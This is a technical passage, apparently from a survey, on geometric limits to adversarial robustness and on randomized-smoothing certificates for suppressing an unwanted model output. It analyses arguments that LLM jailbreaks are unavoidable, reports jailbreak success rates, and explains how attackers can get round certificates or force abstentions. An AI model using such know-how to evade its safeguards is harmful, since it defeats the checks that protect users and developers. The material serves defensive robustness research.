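In their main experiment, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched from each copy for the nearest error, taking 200 steps along the network's gradients. They then compared the median distance with the maximum allowed by the isoperimetric inequality. For all five networks, the median was already close to that maximum. A search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. Even so, reshaping the region could move errors only a little farther from noisy images, so a developer who wants more distance has to reduce the error rate in noise.

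Low error rates on noisy images are hard to achieve. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. The inequality implies that half of the noisy copies of each of these images lie within 0.31 of an error, while the noise moves a copy by about 5.5. A median distance of 5 to the nearest error with σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

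The inequality doesn't constrain clean images as strictly, so Ford and colleagues tested those separately. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the errors formed a half-space, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the clean image, and most test images came close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

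One of their examples concerns a single unwanted output, as suppression does. When they added noise of length about 31 to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The half-space rule predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246 from the clean photograph, and they found one at 0.189 by searching. They also found an error with a different label, "indri", at 0.024. So the distance to one particular output can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

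A network can also be more robust to small changes in clean images yet make more errors in noise. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small changes to clean digits, but its accuracy in noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network apparently rounds pixels to black or white, which helps against small changes to each pixel but fails under larger ones.

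### Spheres, cubes and other spaces

Normal noise is convenient because the tester chooses it and so knows the distribution exactly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, asked what follows for images themselves, first on a sphere and then in the unit cube, where each of the n numbers lies between 0 and 1. If a region fills a share μ of the cube, the share of the cube within Euclidean distance r of it is at least

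Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + √(2π) × r)

This is the Gaussian inequality with σ replaced by 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a standard normal point into a uniform point in the cube, and because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), this multiplies distances by at most that factor. If one in a million uniformly random images elicits an output, at least half of all uniformly random images are within 1.90 of one that does. For comparison, two random images of CIFAR-10 size are typically 22.6 apart.

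Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about classifiers. Choose a class whose label covers at most half of the cube, so that other labels cover at least half. Let U be the highest density of that class's images relative to the uniform distribution. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within ε of another label, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

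If U is 1, this gives 99.97% at ε = 1. A similar bound for the number of changed pixel values is 1 − 2U × exp(−ε²/n). With U still at 1, changing 128 of an image's 3,072 pixel values is enough for 99% of images.

The result is weak if distance means the largest change to any single number. For example, the region where the first number exceeds 0.99 has measure 0.01. To reach it, the median image must change that number by 0.49, almost half the full range. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that this weakness comes from the cube and not from their method of proof.

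Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a more general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. For any space with a distribution and a distance, let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set of measure at least one half. The space is "concentrated" if α(b) falls quickly as b grows. If E has measure above α(b), then at least half of all inputs lie within b of E. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from E would form a set of measure at least one half, and all of E would lie further than b from that set, which is impossible because E has measure above α(b). Applying the definition again to the inputs within b of E shows that all but a share of at most α(b) lie within 2b of E.

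Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the argument works when E is any undesired set of inputs, not just a set of errors, so it applies directly to eliciting regions. It also holds for many spaces, including spheres, cubes, normal distributions, random orderings of a list, and any sequence of independent draws.

### Strings of tokens

Independent draws are the case closest to language. Suppose a prompt consists of n tokens, each drawn independently, though not necessarily from the same distribution. Let f(x) be the number of substitutions needed to turn prompt x into an eliciting one. Changing one token changes f by at most one, so a standard result on bounded differences, McDiarmid's inequality, limits how far f strays from its average a:

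Pr[f ≤ a − b] ≤ exp(−2b²/n)

The same limit holds for Pr[f ≥ a + b]. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the first inequality in an unusual direction. On the eliciting region f is zero, so taking b = a gives μ ≤ exp(−2a²/n), and therefore

a ≤ √(n × ln(1/μ) / 2)

For 1,000 tokens and μ of one in a million, the average distance a is at most 83 substitutions. The upper-side inequality then implies that at least half of all prompts are at a distance of at most a + √(n × ln 2 / 2), where the second term is about 19. So at least half of all 1,000-token strings are within about 102 substitutions of one that elicits the output. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025), a paper on distinguishing probability distributions, uses the same two-sided argument with Azuma's related inequality.

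Some regions come fairly close to this limit. For example, the vocabulary can be divided into two equally likely halves, with E containing the strings that have unusually many tokens from the first half. The number of first-half tokens has a standard deviation of 15.8, so a one-in-a-million region starts about 75 tokens above the average, and the median string needs about 75 substitutions to enter it.

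The limit on distance is correct but of little use for the region of prompts containing "audit override nine". This region has a tiny measure among 50-token prompts, so the formula shows only that half of all prompts are within about 30 substitutions of it, when every prompt is actually within three.

The limit grows with the square root of the prompt's length. For a region with a measure of one in a million, it is 23 substitutions for 50 tokens, 102 for 1,000 and 1,017 for 100,000, or about 45%, 10% and 1% of the prompt. The same limit applies to edit distance, which is never larger than the number of substitutions.

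The next table compares the four kinds of space for a region of measure one in a million, with n = 3,072 throughout:

| Distribution of inputs | Distance | Half of inputs lie within | Typical distance between two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, σ = 1 | Euclidean | 4.75 | 78 |
| Uniform in the unit cube | Euclidean | 1.90 | 22.6 |
| Uniform on the unit sphere | Along the surface | 0.086 | 1.57 |
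| Independent tokens, large vocabulary | Substitutions | 178 | Nearly 3,072 |

In each case the region is within 5 to 9% of the typical distance between two unrelated inputs.

### An argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use related geometry to argue that safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give replies its developers trained it to avoid. They divide a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (how it asks). They represent a model's response to a prompt as a point in the simplex, the set of all lists of probabilities over n possible replies. The point is in the harmful zone if harmful replies have a total probability of at least p.

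They make two main assumptions. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but does not remove them, and an attacker who rewords the query can move the model's point a distance ε towards the harmful zone. Under these assumptions, the attacker succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + √(n−1) × ε))

The bracketed term estimates the share of the simplex that lies further than ε from the harmful zone, and the quantity a rises with the proportion of possible replies that are harmful. The factor γₛ is the highest density, relative to uniform, of the model's point in that part of the simplex. The point is random because the theorem draws the model at random from those that training might produce. The theorem therefore applies isoperimetry to outputs, with a probability over models, and gives no information about how close one prompt is to another.

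The result depends mostly on the assumption about the attacker. Total variation, one of the distances that Su and colleagues allow, is the amount of probability that must move to turn one list into another. Every safe point is within p of the harmful zone by that measure, because moving p of probability onto harmful replies is enough to reach it. An attacker who can always move the point by ε ≥ p therefore always succeeds, and the proof needs no geometry. Su and colleagues recommend a very small p, because an attacker can repeat the request about 1/p times. For the access code, the assumption would be that some rewording raises the code's probability by the threshold τ, which a global certificate at τ would rule out.

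For an attacker with less reach, the density factor can make the bound uninformative. Suppose there are 100 possible replies, half of them harmful, with p = 0.01, and training always produces a model that gives one fixed refusal with probability above 0.99. The safe zone fills only about 3 × 10⁻⁷² of the simplex, so a randomly chosen point would almost certainly be harmful. But the trained models all lie in a corner that fills 10⁻¹⁹⁸ of the simplex, so their density relative to uniform is at least 10¹⁹⁸. Multiplying this density by the safe zone's share of the simplex gives far more than 1, so the lower bound on the attacker's probability of success is negative.

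Experiments give much better evidence that jailbreaks exist. Su and colleagues tried eleven methods, including asking directly, on a model with standard safety training. The methods had an average success rate of 42%, which fell to 37% when the training was changed as their theory suggested. These results show that suppression failed in this model, but they don't show that it must fail in every model.

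### Real inputs may occupy a tiny part of the space

The theorems for cubes, spheres and independent tokens apply to ordinary inputs only if those inputs are spread out as the theorems assume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) centre their objection on this condition in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They argue that people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so a robust classifier of natural images seems to exist, and some property of natural images must keep the theorems from applying to it.

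Pal and colleagues answer that images of one class lie in a set of very small volume. They call this concentration, but it is almost the opposite of what Mahloujifar and colleagues mean by the word. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a distribution concentrated when most of its points lie near any set of reasonable measure, as uniform points in a cube do. In Pal and colleagues' sense, photographs are concentrated if nearly all of them lie in a tiny part of the cube.

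Pal and colleagues show that robustness requires data concentrated in a small volume. If all inputs are scaled to fit in the unit ball, and a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of them even after an attacker changes each by up to ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a set whose volume is at most C × e^(−nε). Here C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class, and n is the number of input dimensions. The bound holds because the safe inputs must lie deeper than ε inside the class's region, and in high dimensions shrinking a region by ε removes nearly all of its volume. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹³³.

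Small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small set. If the sets are also mostly more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

They illustrate this with two equally common classes on a sphere. The distances of class 1 inputs from a point P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper bound near P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee errors. If a classifier labels everything within 0.1 of P as class 1, changes of 0.01 can cause errors on only about 10% of class 1 and, in high dimensions, on almost none of class 2. If class 1 were instead uniform over the same region in 3,072 dimensions, all but a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of it would be within 0.01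 of the region's edge.

This objection largely succeeds for natural images. The cube theorem needs U to be modest, but at CIFAR-10 size U is at least 2³⁰⁷² for a class that fills only half of the cube's width in every direction. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. With the class volumes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated for seed pictures, this threshold rises to about 20. Changes of that size are far larger than those that fool real classifiers.

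Shafahi and colleagues anticipated much of this. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width of the images doubles the Euclidean change needed to fool every classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely at widths of 28, 56 and 112. But at nearly equal dimension, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than MNIST ones. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of photographs. They also suggest adding a little random noise to real images, which gives the data a positive volume even if the original images have none. The conclusion then applies to the noisy images, as it does in Ford and colleagues' work.

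Pal and colleagues prove that robust classifiers exist, but they give no general way to find one. For data near a few flat, low-dimensional sets, they construct a robust classifier and certify it on flat-sided regions that can extend far in some directions.

The limit can fail for text when tokens depend on one another. Suppose 99% of an assistant's traffic is one fixed 1,000-token template and the other 1% is a second template that differs from it at every position. If only the second template elicits the code, the region has measure 0.01, yet the first template is 1,000 substitutions away from it. If the tokens were independent, half of all prompts would be within about 67 substitutions of a region with that measure, but here the first token determines all the others. Real traffic lies somewhere between this extreme and independent tokens, and none of these theorems gives a distance for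 it.

### Regions that need not exist

All of the limits on distance to a region assume that the region has positive measure. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) separates these limits, in which vulnerability follows from existing errors, from results that hold for every classifier, including one with no errors on ordinary inputs. The second kind depends on how close inputs with different correct answers are to each other. If two classes are equally common, each input from one can be paired with an input from the other. Let s be the smallest share of pairs more than ε apart that any such pairing can achieve. In every remaining pair, an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can turn one input into the other. No classifier can give that input both labels, so the attacker can cause an error on at least one input in the pair. The error rate under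 attack is therefore at least (1 − s)/2.

This conflict does not arise for an output that a model should never produce. A classifier that must recognise stop signs has to give that label to some inputs, but an assistant that always refuses has an empty eliciting region for the access code, which violates no isoperimetric inequality. If the assistant should instead give the code to engineers and withhold it from customers, some inputs must elicit it. Dohmatob's argument then applies if customers can write prompts close to the engineers' prompts.

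Even when the region has positive measure, these inequalities limit certificates only at typical inputs from the named distribution. A developer can still certify a large radius at a particular prompt that lies far from the region. Showing that most ordinary prompts are far from the region does not protect the system, because an attacker can start from an atypical prompt next to the region.

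## Randomized smoothing: what it certifies outside and inside a large region

The isoperimetric limits apply to a model's eliciting region as it stands. Randomized smoothing changes that region, because the smoothed model takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and gives an output only where enough of those copies elicit it. The resulting proofs don't depend on the network's internals, so they work for networks too large to analyse directly.

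### The algorithm

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. To certify the smoothed model's answer at an image x:

1. Make 100 copies of x, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Run the base model on them and note the most common answer, A.
2. Make n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many give the answer A.
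3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on A's true share of the noise. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, for example, p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. The second step needs fresh copies because the winner of a small vote has often received more than its expected share by chance, so reusing those copies would bias the estimate upwards.

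The certificate for each image can be false with probability up to α. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even error rates below 0.1% rule out smoothing wherever a guarantee must be absolute.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the answer A has a share of at least p_A of the noise around x, and every other answer has a share of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed model gives the answer A at every input closer to x than

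R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The algorithm makes the cautious choice p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduces this to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof works out how quickly a vote can change as the input moves. Let E be the region where the base model gives some particular answer, and let q be its share of the noise around x. An attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, a distance r, and the whole cloud of noise moves with it. At any point z, the density of the moved noise divided by the density of the original noise is

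exp((2δ·(z − x) − r²) / (2σ²))

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. So among all regions that hold a share q of the original noise, the one whose share grows most after the move is the set of points where the ratio is highest, which is a half-space in the direction of δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, uses the same reasoning.

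The boundary of the half-space is −σΦ⁻¹(q) from x. The move brings it closer by r, which raises the half-space's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). No other region that starts with share q can end with more. The same argument in the opposite direction gives the smallest possible share, Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). When r is below R, A's smallest possible share is larger than any other answer's largest possible share.

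The radius R is tight, meaning the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger one, because a base model's region could be a half-space. For any move δ longer than R, some base model has the same vote shares at x but a different smoothed answer at x + δ. Knowing more about the base model might justify a larger radius.

### Outside and inside the region

To suppress an unwanted output, the system only has to check whether the base model produces it on each noisy copy of the input. Let q be the share of copies on which it does. The system withholds the output unless q is above one half.

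If q = 0.3, the theorem implies that the system does not give the output at x or anywhere within −σΦ⁻¹(0.3) ≈ 0.52σ of x. If q = 0.6, it implies that the system gives the output at x and everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25σ of x. Suppression has then failed, and a better method of proof could not help, because the system does produce the output there.

The yes-or-no rule matters when there are many possible answers. In an ordinary vote, an output with 30% of the copies would win if no other answer had more. If another answer had 40%, the general formula would give a radius of only 0.14σ, because the 40% answer must stay ahead throughout that radius. The yes-or-no vote gives a radius of 0.52σ in both cases.

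Certificates for wrong answers are common on ordinary photographs. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) smoothed an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5. At radius 0.14, they could certify the answer for 70.06% of images, but the answer was both certified and correct for only 56.08% of images. The other certified images, about 14% of the total, have a wrong label that is certified to persist under every change within that radius.

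An attacker can also obtain a large certified radius for a wrong label, so a large radius does not show that the label is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes large but inconspicuous changes to an image to push it deep into the region of a wrong label. In one example, the altered image had a certified radius of 0.24 for the wrong label, while the original ImageNet photograph had a radius of 0.13.

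### Which regions smoothing removes

The vote depends on the region's share of the noise around the input, not on the region's dimension or number of pieces. For a region with 1% of the noise, the certified radius at the centre is 2.33σ whether the region is one half-space or the 100 perpendicular ones described earlier. With the 100 half-spaces, the smoothed model is safer than the certificate implies, because an attacker has to move the input about 3.7σ before most of the noise falls in the region.

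Smoothing can remove a region that extends without limit in nearly every direction. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a slab, the space between two parallel flat boundaries. If the slab is 1.2σ thick, it never contains more than 45% of the noise, so the smoothed model doesn't give the output at any input. The theorem doesn't establish this. It certifies a radius of only 0.12σ at the middle of the slab, because a half-space could contain the same 45% of the noise.

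Smoothing leaves a half-space unchanged. The noise is symmetrical, so most of an input's noisy copies fall in the half-space exactly when the input does. So if the eliciting region is a half-space, no amount of noise removes it, even if its measure is one in a billion. The theorem does, however, certify the exact distance to it.

Balls are much easier to remove. In d dimensions, noise moves a copy by about σ√d, so even at the centre of a ball of radius R, most copies fall outside once σ exceeds about R/√d. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), with a threshold of R√(2/d) for a two-way vote. For CIFAR-10 images, smoothing with σ = 0.25 removes any eliciting region inside a ball of radius 13.8, which is more than half the typical distance between two random images.

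This would allow a developer to remove any output that the base model gives only for valid images. Every valid image lies within √d/2 of a uniformly grey one, so the eliciting region would disappear once σ exceeded 0.71. But the base model also gives answers for images with pixel values outside the valid range, and that much noise pushes many of the values in a noisy copy outside it. The vote then depends largely on how the base model treats invalid images.

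Mohapatra and colleagues also study regions that are unbounded but narrow, such as cones. These shrink by an amount proportional to σ, but they never disappear.

Smoothing can enlarge a region that surrounds an input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that large unbounded regions expand as bounded ones shrink, and calls this a serious fairness problem because some classes gain at the expense of others. When the goal is to suppress an output, smoothing can even produce that output at inputs where the base model never did. For example, the earlier region contains everything more than 57 units from x₀. With σ = 1, only about 1% of the noise lands in it, so the smoothed model is safe at x₀. With σ = 1.1, more than 99.9999% does, so the smoothed model gives the output at x₀ and everywhere within about 5.6 of it.

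### The limit set by sampling

Even if every sampled copy gives the same answer, a finite sample cannot show that the answer's share is exactly 1. After n copies that all agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius anyone can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001, the limits are as follows:

| Noisy copies, none eliciting | Upper bound on q | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
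| 100 | 6.7% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00069% | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the limit for 100,000 copies to 4σ. Using ten times as many copies raises the limit by only about 0.5σ, and a radius of 6σ would take about seven billion. The limit applies even to a base model that never produces the output.

For most images, the certified radius is well below the limit, because the model does not give all the noisy copies the same answer. Extra copies increase the radius little for these images too. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. A formula in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025)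 implies that 100,000 copies give about 98% of the average radius that unlimited copies would give. The formula assumes that the top answer has at least 70% of the vote on nearly every input.

### Choosing the amount of noise

Taking more noisy copies adds little to the radius, so a much larger radius requires a larger σ. Wider noise also dilutes bounded eliciting regions more, but it destroys detail that the base model needs to do its task. Training the base model on noisy images helps, because ordinary training images look almost nothing like heavily noised ones.

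In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 ImageNet test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that get the correct label with at least the stated radius. The last column gives the same smoothed model's accuracy when no radius is required.

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
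| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

One summary table in the paper lists the 19% under σ = 0.50. That must be a mistake, since the sampling limit for σ = 0.50 is 1.9, and the paper's detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1.00.

A change of Euclidean length 1 is small. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, it could alter 100 pixels by 25 each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

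The loss of accuracy is uneven. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at several noise levels and compared the ten classes:

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correct answers | Average radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

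In the last column, a wrong answer counts as a radius of zero. The values there peak at around σ = 0.5, after which the extra errors outweigh the larger radii. Errors are especially common on cats. At σ = 1.00, one of the classifiers recognised 22% of cats, compared with 68% of ships.

Base models trained without noise did far worse. At σ = 0.5, their accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on the best class. These networks apparently gave nearly every noisy image the same label. If that label were the unwanted one, the smoothed model would output it for almost every input.

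Certifying large radii requires more noise than certifying small ones, and the extra noise reduces accuracy everywhere. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore lets the noise level σ vary from input to input, and proves that the theorem still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. Without that condition, an attacker could change the noise level by perturbing the input.

### Accuracy since 2019

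Adversarially training the base model clearly improved certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists randomized smoothing with adversarial training at 45% certified accuracy on ImageNet for radius 1.0 and 28% for radius 2.0, up from 37% and 19% in 2019.

Another approach uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier classifies it. This works well at small radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that at larger radii the diffusion model misjudges the noise and the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model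 via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a network to classify noisy images in a single step. On ImageNet, they report beating diffusion-based methods by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii.

The largest recent claim uses a different distance, the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 by this measure, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. Its method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs no such approximation, so the newer results are equally rigorous only if their proof also accounts for the approximation's error.

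None of these percentages quite measures what a developer needs for suppression. Certified accuracy counts an input only if the model is certified to give the correct label, while suppression only requires a certificate that the model won't give one particular label. An image whose noisy copies are classified as twenty different breeds of dog may have no certified label, yet have a strong certificate against "stop sign". Certificates can also make a model look better than it is. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a model that gives the same answer to every input has a certificate at every radius, and recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

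### When only part of the input space counts

Many systems accept only certain inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricting what an attacker may submit never invalidates a smoothing certificate, because the certificate covers every input within the radius, permitted or not. A system is harder to certify if it also discards some of the noisy copies and takes the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) works out what the vote certifies in that case.

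Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the remaining ones are harmless. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the theorem concerns shares of all the noise, and here the harmless survivors make up 9% of it and the eliciting ones 1%. These shares give

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.49σ

Khilji and colleagues prove that the second calculation is always valid. The first can fail because moving the input also changes how many copies survive. In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. Those below −1 get label 0 and those above 1 get label 1, so by symmetry the vote changes at 0. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving copies. The first calculation would therefore give a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes after a move of 0.1. The second calculation, which uses shares of all the noise,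 gives exactly 0.1. In general, a majority among the surviving copies certifies no radius, because for any such majority and any distance, some filter makes the answer change within that distance of the input.

The usual formula does hold for the retained copies if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of valid images is convex, but discarding invalid copies is impractical because only about one in 10⁶² would remain for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25. Clipping every out-of-range value to 0 or 1 is much better. Clipping applies the same rule to every copy, so it counts as part of the base model, and the original theorem applies unchanged.

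This mistake has occurred in the released code for AuditVotes, which keeps a noisy copy only if the base model's confidence in its answer is above 0.9, then computes radii from each label's share of the kept copies. On CIFAR-10, this calculation gives a certified accuracy of 60.07% at radius 0.5. The valid calculation gives 32.02%, and smoothing with no filter gives 39.17%. Among 128 images, Khilji and colleagues found 12 whose label changes within the radius computed from the kept copies.

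For some non-convex filters, they can also certify directly from shares of the surviving copies, provided they can bound how widely those copies spread wherever the input moves. With one such filter and 2,000 test images, this method certified 381 correct answers at radius 0.5, while using shares of all the noisy copies certified none. Smoothing without a filter certified 529.

### The certificate belongs to the vote

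Smoothing does not change the base model. If exactly 0.1% of the noisy copies of the panda photograph from Ford and colleagues get the label "miniature poodle", with noise of σ about 0.08, a yes-or-no vote among noisy copies provably never returns that label within 0.246 of the photograph. The base model still returns it for an input 0.189 away, so the guarantee does not hold against anyone who can run the base model directly or see its answers on individual copies.

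A deployed system can vote over only a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 are usually enough to give an answer without a certified radius. With a 0.1% limit on errors, their ImageNet model abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who moves an input almost to the edge of its certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force the system to abstain.

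Further inside the radius, the vote is safe even with few copies. Suppose q = 0.01 at x, so the radius is 2.33σ, and the attacker moves a distance σ. At most 9% of the noisy copies then elicit the output, and the chance that they form a majority in a vote of 100 copies is below 10⁻²³. If the system instead returned the base model's answer to a single noisy copy, the output would appear up to 9% of the time, even though the certificate holds.

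Seferis and colleagues applied the yes-or-no vote to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads an image and a text prompt and replies in text. Earlier attacks had used altered images to make such models comply with harmful requests. Their system adds Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) to the image but not the prompt, and a second model, Google's Gemma 2, classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. The average certified radius was similar to those for image classifiers. One of the prompts they plotted got no certificate because most replies to it under noise were harmful. The certificates cover changes to the image only, since words have no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise.

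The result also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues prove that the judge's count is safe to use if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it errs equally often on harmful and harmless replies. Suppose 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge labels 40% of those harmless but never labels a harmless reply harmful. It then labels 64% of all replies harmless, and the procedure certifies a harmless majority when only 40% are harmless. A safer rule needs a limit ε on the share of harmful replies that the judge misses. If the judge labels a share h of all replies harmless, the true harmless share is at least (h − ε)/(1 − ε), which is 40% in this example.

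## How local certificates scale with dimension and model size

The Euclidean radius that randomized smoothing certifies depends on σ and the vote shares but not on the number of dimensions d, so a larger image does not automatically get a smaller radius. Dimension does matter for other measures of distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel.

### Small changes to every pixel

The p-norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and as p grows the p-norm approaches the largest single change. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for p above 2, smoothing with independent noise of standard deviation σ on each number can certify a radius of at most the order of

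σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For the largest single change, this is σ/√d.

The proof needs only one kind of region, the images whose pixel values add up to more than some threshold. Noise changes this sum by about σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε changes the sum by dε, so an ε of zσ/√d is enough to shift it by z standard deviations. When d is large, the sum is almost normally distributed whatever noise each pixel receives, so other kinds of independent noise can't do much better than normal noise. If 1% of noisy copies elicit the output, normal noise certifies a change of up to 2.33σ/√d to every pixel at once. The theorem's ceiling for any symmetric independent noise with the same σ is 7.07σ/√d. Uniform noise has a much lower ceiling of about 3.5σ/d.

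To convert a Euclidean radius into a guaranteed per-pixel one, divide by √d, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. In brightness levels, on the scale from 0 to 255, this gives:

| Euclidean radius | Per-pixel radius, CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 3.0 | 13.8 levels | 2.0 levels |

To certify an image against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, a developer needs a Euclidean radius of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ, so the ImageNet certificate needs a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. In the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet had already dropped to 12% at a radius of 3.

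This calculation can understate the per-pixel radius for large images because it holds σ fixed while d grows. If each pixel becomes a k × k block of identical pixels, as in the enlarged MNIST digits described earlier, the base model can average each block and tolerate a σ that is k times as large. The Euclidean radius and √d both grow by a factor of k, so the per-pixel radius stays the same. Extra dimensions reduce the per-pixel radius only if they carry detail that the base model needs and the noise destroys.

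The same point applies to a stronger claim in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), that even the Euclidean radius shrinks as 1/√d. The bound cited in the paper multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For normal noise that radius is about σ√d, so the product is about 5σ in any dimension. The paper's plot shows a decline because it sets σ to 1/√d.

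Their method splits an image into two half-size images by taking alternate pixels, smooths each one separately and adds the votes. If an answer gets the same share p of the votes in both halves, the certified radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), compared with σΦ⁻¹(p) for ordinary smoothing. They report substantial gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But if neighbouring pixels were identical, ordinary smoothing of the whole image with noise of √2σ would give the same radius, so the gains probably come from how well the networks use the smaller images rather than from overcoming a limit imposed by dimension.

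### A limit for every kind of noise

Kumar and colleagues assume that the noise on each pixel is independent. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a no-go theorem that drops this assumption and even lets the noise differ arbitrarily from one input to the next. They ask two things of a smoothing scheme:

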